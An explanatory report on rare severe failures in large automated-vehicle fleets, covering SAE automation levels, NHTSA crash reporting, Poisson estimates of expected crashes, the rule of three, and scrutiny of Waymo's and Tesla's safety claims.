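# Rare severe failures in large fleets of automated vehicles, driver inattention and the safe stop

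## Who is driving, and who must act when the system fails

In automated driving, software steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle for a sustained period, while a person does less of the work or none of it. On public roads in late 2026 it mostly takes two forms. Robotaxi companies run cars with nobody at the wheel, and ordinary owners drive cars that control lane position and speed while the owner keeps watch. A severe failure is any failure of the driving system, or of the people and services backing it up, that kills or seriously injures someone or easily could have. One motorist may never experience such a failure, but a company whose cars cover millions of miles a week should expect to. How much harm it causes depends a good deal on who was supposed to notice it and who was supposed to act, and these roles fall to different parties in different kinds of automation.

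### One motorway trip, three arrangements

Engineers and regulators mostly classify vehicle automation by the levels in J3016, a document from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that could drive anywhere). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for large fleets, and they differ in who watches the road and who acts when the system fails.

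A car is travelling at 65 mph in the middle lane of a motorway. Spray and dirt cover its forward camera, and the software can no longer find the lane markings.

In a car with supervised automation (Level 2), the system holds lane and speed, but the driver must watch and act when it fails. NHTSA says the driver must "remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A chime may sound when the camera is blinded, but the driver cannot count on it. If the software keeps steering on a wrong estimate of where the lane runs, only the driver can notice. A failure that the system does not detect, and so gives no warning of, is called a silent failure.

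With conditional automation (Level 3), the system monitors the road and the person may look away until a takeover request signals that they must resume driving. The system issues this request when it detects the blocked camera. This works for faults the system can detect, but in a silent failure it issues no request, and the person has no particular reason to be looking up.

In driverless operation (Level 4), the system both monitors the road and responds to failures. Anyone on board is a passenger, so the car must handle the blind camera with its remaining sensors and stop if it cannot continue. Remote assistance staff may still respond to the vehicle's requests for help or suggest a path, but they do not directly drive it.

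The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed the system for. If that set excludes heavy spray, the car in this example had left its domain before the dirt reached the lens. When the system cannot continue, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the vehicle to stop itself. The minimal risk condition ("mitigated risk condition" in the United Nations rules of 2026) is the stable, stopped state that the vehicle should reach when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped in the middle lane is in much more danger than one stopped on the hard shoulder.

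A level describes how a maker has divided the work between machine and person, not how well the machine drives. A Level 2 system may drive for hours without a mistake and remain Level 2, because its maker still relies on somebody watching. The same model of car can fall under two levels at once. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab carries paying passengers in Texas with no steering wheel or pedals, while in states where Tesla has no driverless permit, the company tests Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a human driver on board. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found four Cybercab crashes in the federal file for driverless and conditional systems and another four in the file for supervised ones.

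### From a fault to a crash

The blocked camera is a fault, which means that some part of the system is not working as it should. If the car then drifts over the lane line, that is a driving error. If a van in the next lane brakes hard and misses the car, that is a near miss. If the two vehicles touch, it is a crash.

None of these steps guarantees the next, and later ones can happen without earlier ones. Software can misjudge a gap even when every sensor works, and someone else can hit a car that is driving perfectly well. AutoGuide describes driverless Cybercab reports of both kinds. In one, a pickup truck rear-ended a Cybercab stopped in traffic. In another, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at up to 3 mph. Both reports count equally in the total, but only the second provides much evidence about the software.

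NHTSA's definition of a crash includes any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle also counts as involved if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's impact. So if the van swerves away from the drifting car and hits the barrier, the drifting car counts as involved in the crash even if it is undamaged.

Crash statistics then sort crashes by harm. The broadest class covers any injury, even a sore neck. Airbag deployment is useful for comparison because it is something that happens to the vehicle, so it depends less on whether anyone reports being hurt. "Serious injury or worse" covers deaths and injuries such as broken limbs or heavy bleeding, and deaths also have their own class. The classes overlap, and a single fatal crash can fall into all four.

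Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are much rarer than injury crashes in general. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, estimated in June that a typical human driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 serious or fatal injury crashes, or one per 4.5 million miles. It also estimated that, over some 220 million miles in five areas, its vehicles had 707 fewer injury crashes of any kind than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 860 such crashes for human drivers, or one every 255,000 miles. On these estimates, serious crashes are about 17 times rarer, and evidence about them builds up that much more slowly.

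### The two fleets in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. Ramirez reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, October 2026) that it had 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and, according to unnamed sources, planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later. The present size is easier to believe than the plans, because Waymo had already reported 3,067 robotaxis to NHTSA in December 2025, according to the trade site EVMagz. In September Waymo said its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. They were then driving over 4 million miles a week, and if they at least kept to that pace, the total had passed 350 million by the end of November.

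Tesla's driverless fleet is newer, and its size is harder to determine. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* uses the state's public register to count 1,556 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless service in Texas on 25 November, up from 739 on 9 October. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1,321 there a week earlier, but notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Mileage is a better way to compare the two fleets. Tesla claims 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, excluding miles driven with a safety monitor aboard, and Waymo drives more than that in a week.

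The best available figure for the fleets of Chinese operators, including Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, is an indirect estimate. The news agency AFP cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States combined in 2025. Subtracting Waymo's 3,067 leaves about 5,000, most of them presumably Chinese. That figure is a year old and may be out of date, since fleets had just doubled at the time.

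Supervised automation is far more widespread than driverless operation. NHTSA's public page on its crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, reports Level 2 systems on "millions of vehicles" from most manufacturers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, up 67% in a year, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), which is based on the company's quarterly report. More than three quarters of the new cars Tesla delivers in North America now come with it, and drivers in nine EU countries can also use it. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026), a post from a seller of Tesla accessories, repeats Tesla's own total of 13 billion miles by early August. That is roughly 48 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by the end of June, so the gap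 would be large even if Tesla's total were well off.

Conditionally automated cars are far fewer than the vehicles in either fleet. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3. Both systems drive only on certain motorways and within narrow limits. It is uncertain whether buyers could still order either one in late 2026.

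The distinction between company robotaxis and private cars may soon become less clear. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with the first deliveries planned for December in Texas. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) describes the car as entirely dependent on its driving software. Because it has no steering wheel or pedals, its owner could not take over if the software failed, however closely they were watching.

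### What US crash reports record, and what they leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, from June 2025, groups conditional and driverless systems as "automated driving systems" and sets a lower reporting threshold for them than for supervised systems. For both categories, a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A driver who takes over two seconds before impact therefore does not exempt the crash from reporting.

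| What happened | Conditional or driverless | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report on this ground |
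| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | Monthly report | No report |

The two files therefore cannot be compared directly. If a robotaxi scrapes a bollard in a car park, the incident must be reported to NHTSA, but no report is required when a supervised car does the same.

The larger gap is exposure, the miles over which failures could occur. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the files contain counts but no rates. The news site Electrek estimated a rate for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin from 14 reported crashes over roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, and found it was about four times that of human drivers. The human rate is uncertain too. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury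 crashes are never reported to police, so a benchmark based on uncorrected police reports understates how often human drivers crash.

Crash reports for supervised cars also depend on how much data the maker receives. A company must report a crash only once it has notice of it, and most of these cars belong to private owners. Some cars send detailed data to the maker within moments. Others send little, and the maker may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns of more. A maker that reports few crashes may therefore have safe cars or poor data, and readers can't tell which from the reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) urged the agency to close this gap, so that no safety-critical incident goes unreported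 because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. These are close to the three most useful fields for learning why a crash happened. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding its narratives as confidential business information. By the autumn, the circumstances of the four driverless Cybercab crashes, all at 5 mph or less, were public. Tesla had redacted the narratives of the four crashes with test drivers, which included one at 53 mph and both crashes that injured someone.

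The order does not require anyone to report near misses, though NHTSA can look into them if it learns of them in other ways. If the car with the dirty camera drifts across the line at 65 mph and the van's driver brakes in time, nobody has to tell the agency.

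## Why a large fleet makes rare severe failures expected

When a car drifts over a lane line in front of a van, the van's driver may brake in time. But if cars drift often enough, one will eventually drift in front of somebody who brakes too late. A large fleet gives rare combinations of events like this more chances to happen, and a short calculation shows how much more likely they become.

### From a rate per mile to an expected count

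If severe failures occur at a rate of r per mile, a fleet that drives m miles has an expected count of rm. This is the average count across many fleets that each drive m miles at the same rate. At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 208 million miles in a year has an expected count of 2.08 deaths. The actual count that year could be zero, one or several.

At this rate, the probability of driving a single mile without a death is 0.99999999. The probability that the fleet drives all 208 million miles in a year without a death is 0.99999999 to the power of 208 million, or about 0.125. The chance of at least one death in a year is therefore about 88%.

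For any small rate, (1 − r)^m is almost exactly exp(−rm), where exp is the exponential function. That gives the general formula:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−rm)

By the same reasoning, the chance of exactly k failures is exp(−rm) × (rm)^k / k!, which is called the Poisson distribution. For the fleet above, it gives a 12% chance of no deaths in the year, 26% of one, 27% of two and 35% of three or more.

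While rm is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is nearly equal to rm, so doubling the miles roughly doubles the chance. Once rm is well above 1, the chance approaches 100% without reaching it. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, rm is 1 after 100 million miles, and there is still a 37% chance that no one has died. People easily misread such a rate as meaning that every 100 million miles will bring a death.

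### One driver and three fleets

The table applies the formula to one person and to three imaginary fleets. The death rates are illustrative, because nobody yet knows the true rate for a driverless fleet. Waymo has not driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The distances are realistic. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, close to Waymo's present pace, covers about 208 million a year. The distance for one driver comes from Waymo (2026), which equated 170 million miles with 200 lifetimes of driving, or 850,000 miles each.

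| Who is driving | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, over a lifetime | 1 | 850,000 | 0.0085 | 0.8% |
| Fleet, over a year | 1 | 208 million | 2.1 | 88% |
| Fleet ten times safer, over a year | 0.1 | 208 million | 0.21 | 19% |
| Safer fleet with ten times the miles, over a year | 0.1 | 2.08 billion | 2.1 | 88% |

The fleet drives as many miles every day and a half as a person drives in a lifetime. At the same death rate per mile, about one driver in 118 would encounter a death in a lifetime of driving, while the fleet should expect about two deaths a year. If the fleet became ten times safer, roughly four years in five would pass without a death. If it then grew tenfold, deaths would be as frequent as they were at the start, even though each mile would still be ten times safer.

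One death per 100 million miles is close to the current US rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths for the fleet driving 208 million miles would be 2.3, with a 90% chance of at least one. The agency's rate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, compared with 1.05 for the first half of 2025. Rates are usually lower early in the year than later. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026. The council, a US nonprofit, uses a wider definition than NHTSA, which counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

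For serious crashes, a real fleet already resembles the imaginary one. Waymo estimated in September, according to Clubic, that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo, or one per 90 million miles. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the total includes crashes that other people caused. If the rate holds, Waymo should expect about 2.3 such crashes a year at its current mileage. If Waymo reaches the 20,000 cars it is reportedly planning and each drives as far as today's cars do, it should expect nearly one a month. Human drivers covering the same distance would have about 18 a month, based on Waymo's estimates.

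### What the model takes for granted

The formula applies one rate to every mile, but some miles are more dangerous than others. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi. The expected number of deaths for the imaginary fleet would be one a year at the Massachusetts rate and more than three at the Mississippi rate. Adding up the expected counts for each kind of road still gives the right total, but an operator who moves from slow city streets to motorways cannot keep using the old rate.

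In the model, events also occur one at a time, but a single crash can kill several people, so the Poisson formula suits fatal crashes better than deaths. If every ten fatal crashes killed eleven people, 2.08 expected deaths would correspond to 1.89 expected fatal crashes, and the chance of at least one would be 85% instead of 88%. The national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a company has to answer for every fatal crash that involves any of its cars. A fleet that drove exactly as people do would therefore be in more fatal crashes than you would estimate from the death rate alone.

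The assumption most likely to be wrong is independence, meaning that a failure in one car makes a failure in another no more likely. This is doubtful when all the cars run the same software. The expected count of 2.1 would still hold, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. But if failures tend to cluster, the 88% chance of at least one failure would be lower, because the fleet would have more years with none and more years with many, around the same average.

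### Two laws with nearly the same name

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller gave the name "the law of truly large numbers" to the idea that very unlikely things happen when they have enough chances. People often appeal to "the law of large numbers" instead when they mean that a big enough fleet is sure to have a bad crash, but that is a different theorem, which states that the observed rate settles near the true rate as miles accumulate.

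In an example from MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, if an event with a one-in-a-million chance counts as surprising, the United States alone should expect close to 100,000 surprises a year. This assumes that each of about 250 million people, roughly the population at the time, gets one chance a day. For a vehicle fleet, each mile is a chance. The probability of at least one failure in m miles is 1 − exp(−rm), where r is the failure rate per mile. As m grows, this probability approaches 1 only if r is above zero, however small.

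A fleet can be almost certain to have a fatal crash long before anyone can accurately estimate how often it has them. At one death per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one death is already 88% after 208 million miles, as the law of truly large numbers leads us to expect. The law of large numbers, by which the observed rate approaches the true rate, needs far more miles to give a reliable estimate. After 208 million miles, there is still a 12% chance that the observed rate will be zero and a 16% chance that it will be nearly double the true rate or higher.

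The rates of common events can be estimated reliably after far fewer miles than the rates of rare ones. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 crashes over 271 million miles. Under the Poisson model, chance typically moves a count of 180 by about 7%, compared with more than half for a count of three.

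Neither law implies that a crash is ever "due". If the imaginary fleet has a year without deaths, its chance of at least one death in the next year is still 88%, provided the rate and the mileage stay the same. Likewise, a fatal crash in January doesn't lower the risk for the rest of the year.

The law of truly large numbers also applies to kinds of failure. Suppose a system has a thousand weaknesses in handling situations such as a mattress on the road at dusk or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each weakness kills one person per 100 billion miles. Engineers could reasonably call each one negligible, but together they kill one person per 100 million miles, and fixing any one of them lowers the total by only 0.1%.

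### "It was bound to happen"

A fleet may drive so many miles that a severe crash is bound to happen, but that does not show that nobody is at fault when one does.

Over the year, the illustrative fleet was almost certain to have at least one fatal crash, even though any particular crash was very unlikely. The chance of a death in any given mile was one in 100 million, including on the day one occurred. The expected count is useful for planning how many crashes to prepare for, but it doesn't explain why a particular car hit a particular person. That depends on factors such as speed, braking, visibility and the software's decisions.

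Ordinary traffic shows why it is a weak excuse to say that a death was statistically expected. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day, and we can forecast roughly as many deaths for tomorrow. Potter notes that 11,904 of the country's 39,254 road deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit. That share is predictable too, but these deaths are preventable and often criminal, and no court would acquit a drunk driver on the ground that somebody was bound to kill someone that night.

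The law of truly large numbers was meant for coincidences. CHANCE, a university statistics course, uses it to counter both the huge odds that news reports attach to them and the urge to explain them by predestination or extrasensory perception. The law is a good answer to such beliefs about a lottery result, but a crash usually has an ordinary cause that investigators can look for, however large the fleet is.

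On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and reportedly suffered minor injuries. Any fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should expect children to run out in front of its cars. According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had kept to the speed limit and driven with the caution a school area calls for. The size of the fleet does not affect the answer to either question.

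The facts of a crash can also show that the fleet was not at fault. In August, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

The excuse also overlooks companies' influence on the rate, r. Companies choose how fast their cars drive past schools, how many sensors the cars carry and when new software is ready for the road. They also set m when they decide to expand. A company that multiplies r by m and gets 2.1 deaths a year has foreseen those deaths. In negligence law, foreseeing a harm generally strengthens the duty to guard against it.

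Commercial airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, so a few severe accidents are statistically unsurprising even though very few flights end in disaster. Yet under the international rules for air accidents (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention), the country where an accident happens must open an investigation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off, and nobody died. Investigators looked for a specific cause and found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

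Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of air accident investigations and leaves blame to others. Separating the two is useful for road fleets as well, because a crash can be preventable even if nobody was negligent. Perhaps no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the situation, but once an investigation has described it, that defence is much harder to use for a later crash. Investigators could not examine 100 road deaths a day as thoroughly as an airliner accident, but they could examine every severe crash that way in a fleet that has two or three a year.

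If an operator has claimed a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a single death in 208 million miles does not show that the fleet as a whole is more dangerous than claimed, because at that rate at least one death was likely over that distance. Somebody may still have been at fault for the crash.

### Should the count or the rate decide what is acceptable?

The count can rise while the rate falls. By NHTSA's estimates, the US death rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2019, at 1.10 against 1.11 per 100 million miles, but 285 more people died because Americans drove further. These changes are small, and the 2025 figures are still projections. The count and the rate could diverge much more in a fast-growing fleet, as the last row of the table shows.

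Supporters of the rate can point out that people will travel anyway. If robotaxi miles replace miles that people would have driven at ten times the risk, more robotaxi miles mean fewer deaths overall, even as the company's own death count rises. A limit on the count would stop the safest operator first, because it had grown the most. The limit's effect would also depend on how the cars were divided among companies. Ten companies with 2.1 expected deaths each could all pass a limit of three a year, while a single company running the same cars on the same roads would expect 21 deaths and fail.

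Supporters of the count focus on the people who die. Lorraine Martin, head of the National Safety Council, said that "even one death on our roads is too many" while reporting a fall in deaths (Land Line, *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend*, 2026). A family's loss is no smaller because the fleet drove more miles. A practical objection to the rate is that robotaxi miles do not replace human miles one for one. Clubic notes that Waymo's cars often drive empty between fares. If a third of a fleet's miles were empty, it would drive 1.5 miles for every mile with a passenger, and the risk per mile with a passenger would be 1.5 times the risk per mile driven. Cheap rides could also add journeys that nobody would otherwise have made.

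Aggregate figures can also hide who is being hurt. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, but Potter reports that cyclist deaths rose by 4%, to 1,148. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the companies' aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations, playing down edge cases that happen on real roads.

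The rate is a better guide than the count to whether a fleet should be on the road, provided that it is measured over the right miles and compared with the rate for what people would otherwise have done. A large count at a low rate is a poor reason to send passengers back to more dangerous cars. But the larger the count, the harder the operator should work to lower the rate. Suppose a software fix would prevent a tenth of the deaths in a fleet with one death per 100 million miles. If the fleet drives 208 million miles a year, the fix saves about one life every five years. If it drives 2.08 billion miles a year at the same rate, the fix saves about two lives a year and costs about the same to write and test. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is due when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. By that test, a large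 operator may be negligent to leave out a fix that a small operator could defensibly postpone.

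## What accumulated miles can show about rare severe crashes

The calculations so far have assumed a failure rate and predicted how many failures a fleet would have. For a real fleet, the number of failures is known, and the rate has to be estimated from that number and the miles driven. The simplest case to start with is a fleet that has recorded no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a severe failure. Under the Poisson model with failure rate r per mile, the chance of this is exp(−rm), which shrinks as r grows. It falls to 5% when rm = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or when r is about 3/m. At any higher rate, a fleet would drive m miles without a severe failure less than one time in 20. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three.

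Three million miles without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one failure per million miles. This figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since the true rate could be just under it or a thousand times lower.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's whole test fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months.

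Assessing more common events takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Accepting a lower confidence level also reduces the requirement. They note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

### Why more precise answers take billions of miles

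Even if nobody dies in the 275 million miles, they support only the claim that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. After one death, the upper bound on the fatality rate rises from 3/m to about 4.7/m, where m is the number of miles driven, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim. After two deaths, it needs 578 million.

Estimating the rate is harder still, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. A count of k typically varies by about √k, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate. To get within 20%, k must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. A fleet with a tenth of that death rate would need 88 billion.

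Small improvements are also hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were only 5% lower, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

Large improvements can be detected much sooner. If a fleet's death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, 578 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that the fleet is safer, according to an exact Poisson calculation. Waymo should reach that distance by early 2028 even if its fleet stops growing.

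Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, has held up. Waymo accumulated its hundreds of millions of miles by running a taxi service. It treats its crash record as a check after the fact. To decide whether a new version is ready, it uses a "safety case", a structured argument backed by tests and simulation.

### Tesla's 3.11 million miles without an injury

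Tesla claimed in its October 2026 safety report that its robotaxis had injured no one in 3.11 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla Mag, which consulted the report a week later, lists the miles for six cities in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), including 2.1 million in Austin.

This record cannot exclude a rate of about one injury crash per million miles, by the rule of three (3/3.11 = 0.96). However, Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, and a fleet with that rate would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of no injury crashes.

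The other zero counts are weaker evidence. Tesla expected human drivers to have 4.1 airbag crashes, so they would have had a 1.7% chance of having none. It expected 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, so average drivers would have had a 59% chance of having none. The upper bound on the death rate is 96 per 100 million miles, nearly 90 times the human rate.

According to Tesla Mag, the injury count also includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla's example of an excluded crash is one in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Counting that crash would raise the upper bound to 1.5 per million miles, still about half Tesla's human figure of 2.9. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, which includes every injury crash a car is involved in, is 3.25. If Tesla's benchmark is equally broad, Tesla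 has counted crashes against human drivers that it would exclude for its own cars.

The record also does not support a ranking of the two companies. At Waymo's injury rate in Austin, the expected number of injury crashes of all kinds for Tesla's fleet would have been 1.6, so one or two would not be surprising.

Splitting the miles by driving conditions weakens the evidence further. Only 113,000 of them were in rain, which leaves an upper bound of 27 injury crashes per million wet miles. AutoGuide counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the federal file. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and none happened on a highway, so the record covers almost only slow driving. A crash count also misses dangerous driving that has not hurt anyone yet. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that the cars broke speed limits near schools without crashing.

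Tesla had made a similar claim in July, reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Even if "notable" covered every injury, average human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. The evidence was much stronger three months and 2.7 million miles later.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. If these were all driverless and free of injuries, the upper bound would fall to 0.3 per million. But Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. Tesla's counter for driverless miles stood at 3.64 million on 25 October and had risen by about half a million in a week. Reaching 10 million by December would have taken more than twice that pace, so the new total probably includes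 other miles.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a more detailed comparison than any other operator. Its latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo's crash counts come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rates towards the places where its cars drive most. For human drivers, it also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers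 look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human crash rate upward for injuries of any severity, to account for crashes that are not reported to police. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious crashes. Whether a crash counts as serious depends on the police report.

Waymo gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the counts in the table. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

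| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Even the least favourable end of the first interval is a large reduction. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's own rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from one serious crash per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. Two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. The other three areas had none, though human drivers would have had about 16 there.

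The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind.

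The method comes from a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so the evidence on serious crashes has grown almost fivefold since. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark over about 220 million miles to the end of March. That percentage also implies three crashes, so the next 50 million miles apparently added none. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it has the police report.

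### What is known about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in all its crash categories but does not yet report them separately.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024, by far its busiest year of that period. At the national death rate per mile, 0.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so zero deaths was likely even if Waymo's vehicles were no safer than average.

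People have since died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, according to news reports, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. The third death was the one in Dallas in August 2026, when a car threw a man against a Waymo. None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo struck first.

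Three deaths in roughly 300 million miles is about one per 100 million, close to the national rate of 1.1. The comparison is crude because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. It is also too low a benchmark for a single fleet, since it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved. Still, nobody can yet conclude from the death count that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

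Waymo's software appears to have caused no deaths so far. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about one death per 100 million miles, so even a count limited to deaths the software caused can't exclude a rate near the human average for all deaths.

Deaths cannot be reliably estimated from more common crashes, because the ratio between mild and severe crashes does not carry over from people to software. In the figures for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but an estimate of deaths based on it could be wrong in either direction.

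### How well the comparison stands up

The benchmark covers everyone who drives in Waymo's cities, including people who are drunk, exhausted or in very old cars. Critics argue that a new technology should be safer than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

About 30% of US road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. If removing these drivers from the comparison eliminated the same share of the 58 expected serious crashes, 40 would remain, and Waymo's reduction would be 93%. Waymo also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison driver would have to be more than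 six times safer than the average one to cast doubt on whether Waymo has any advantage in serious crashes.

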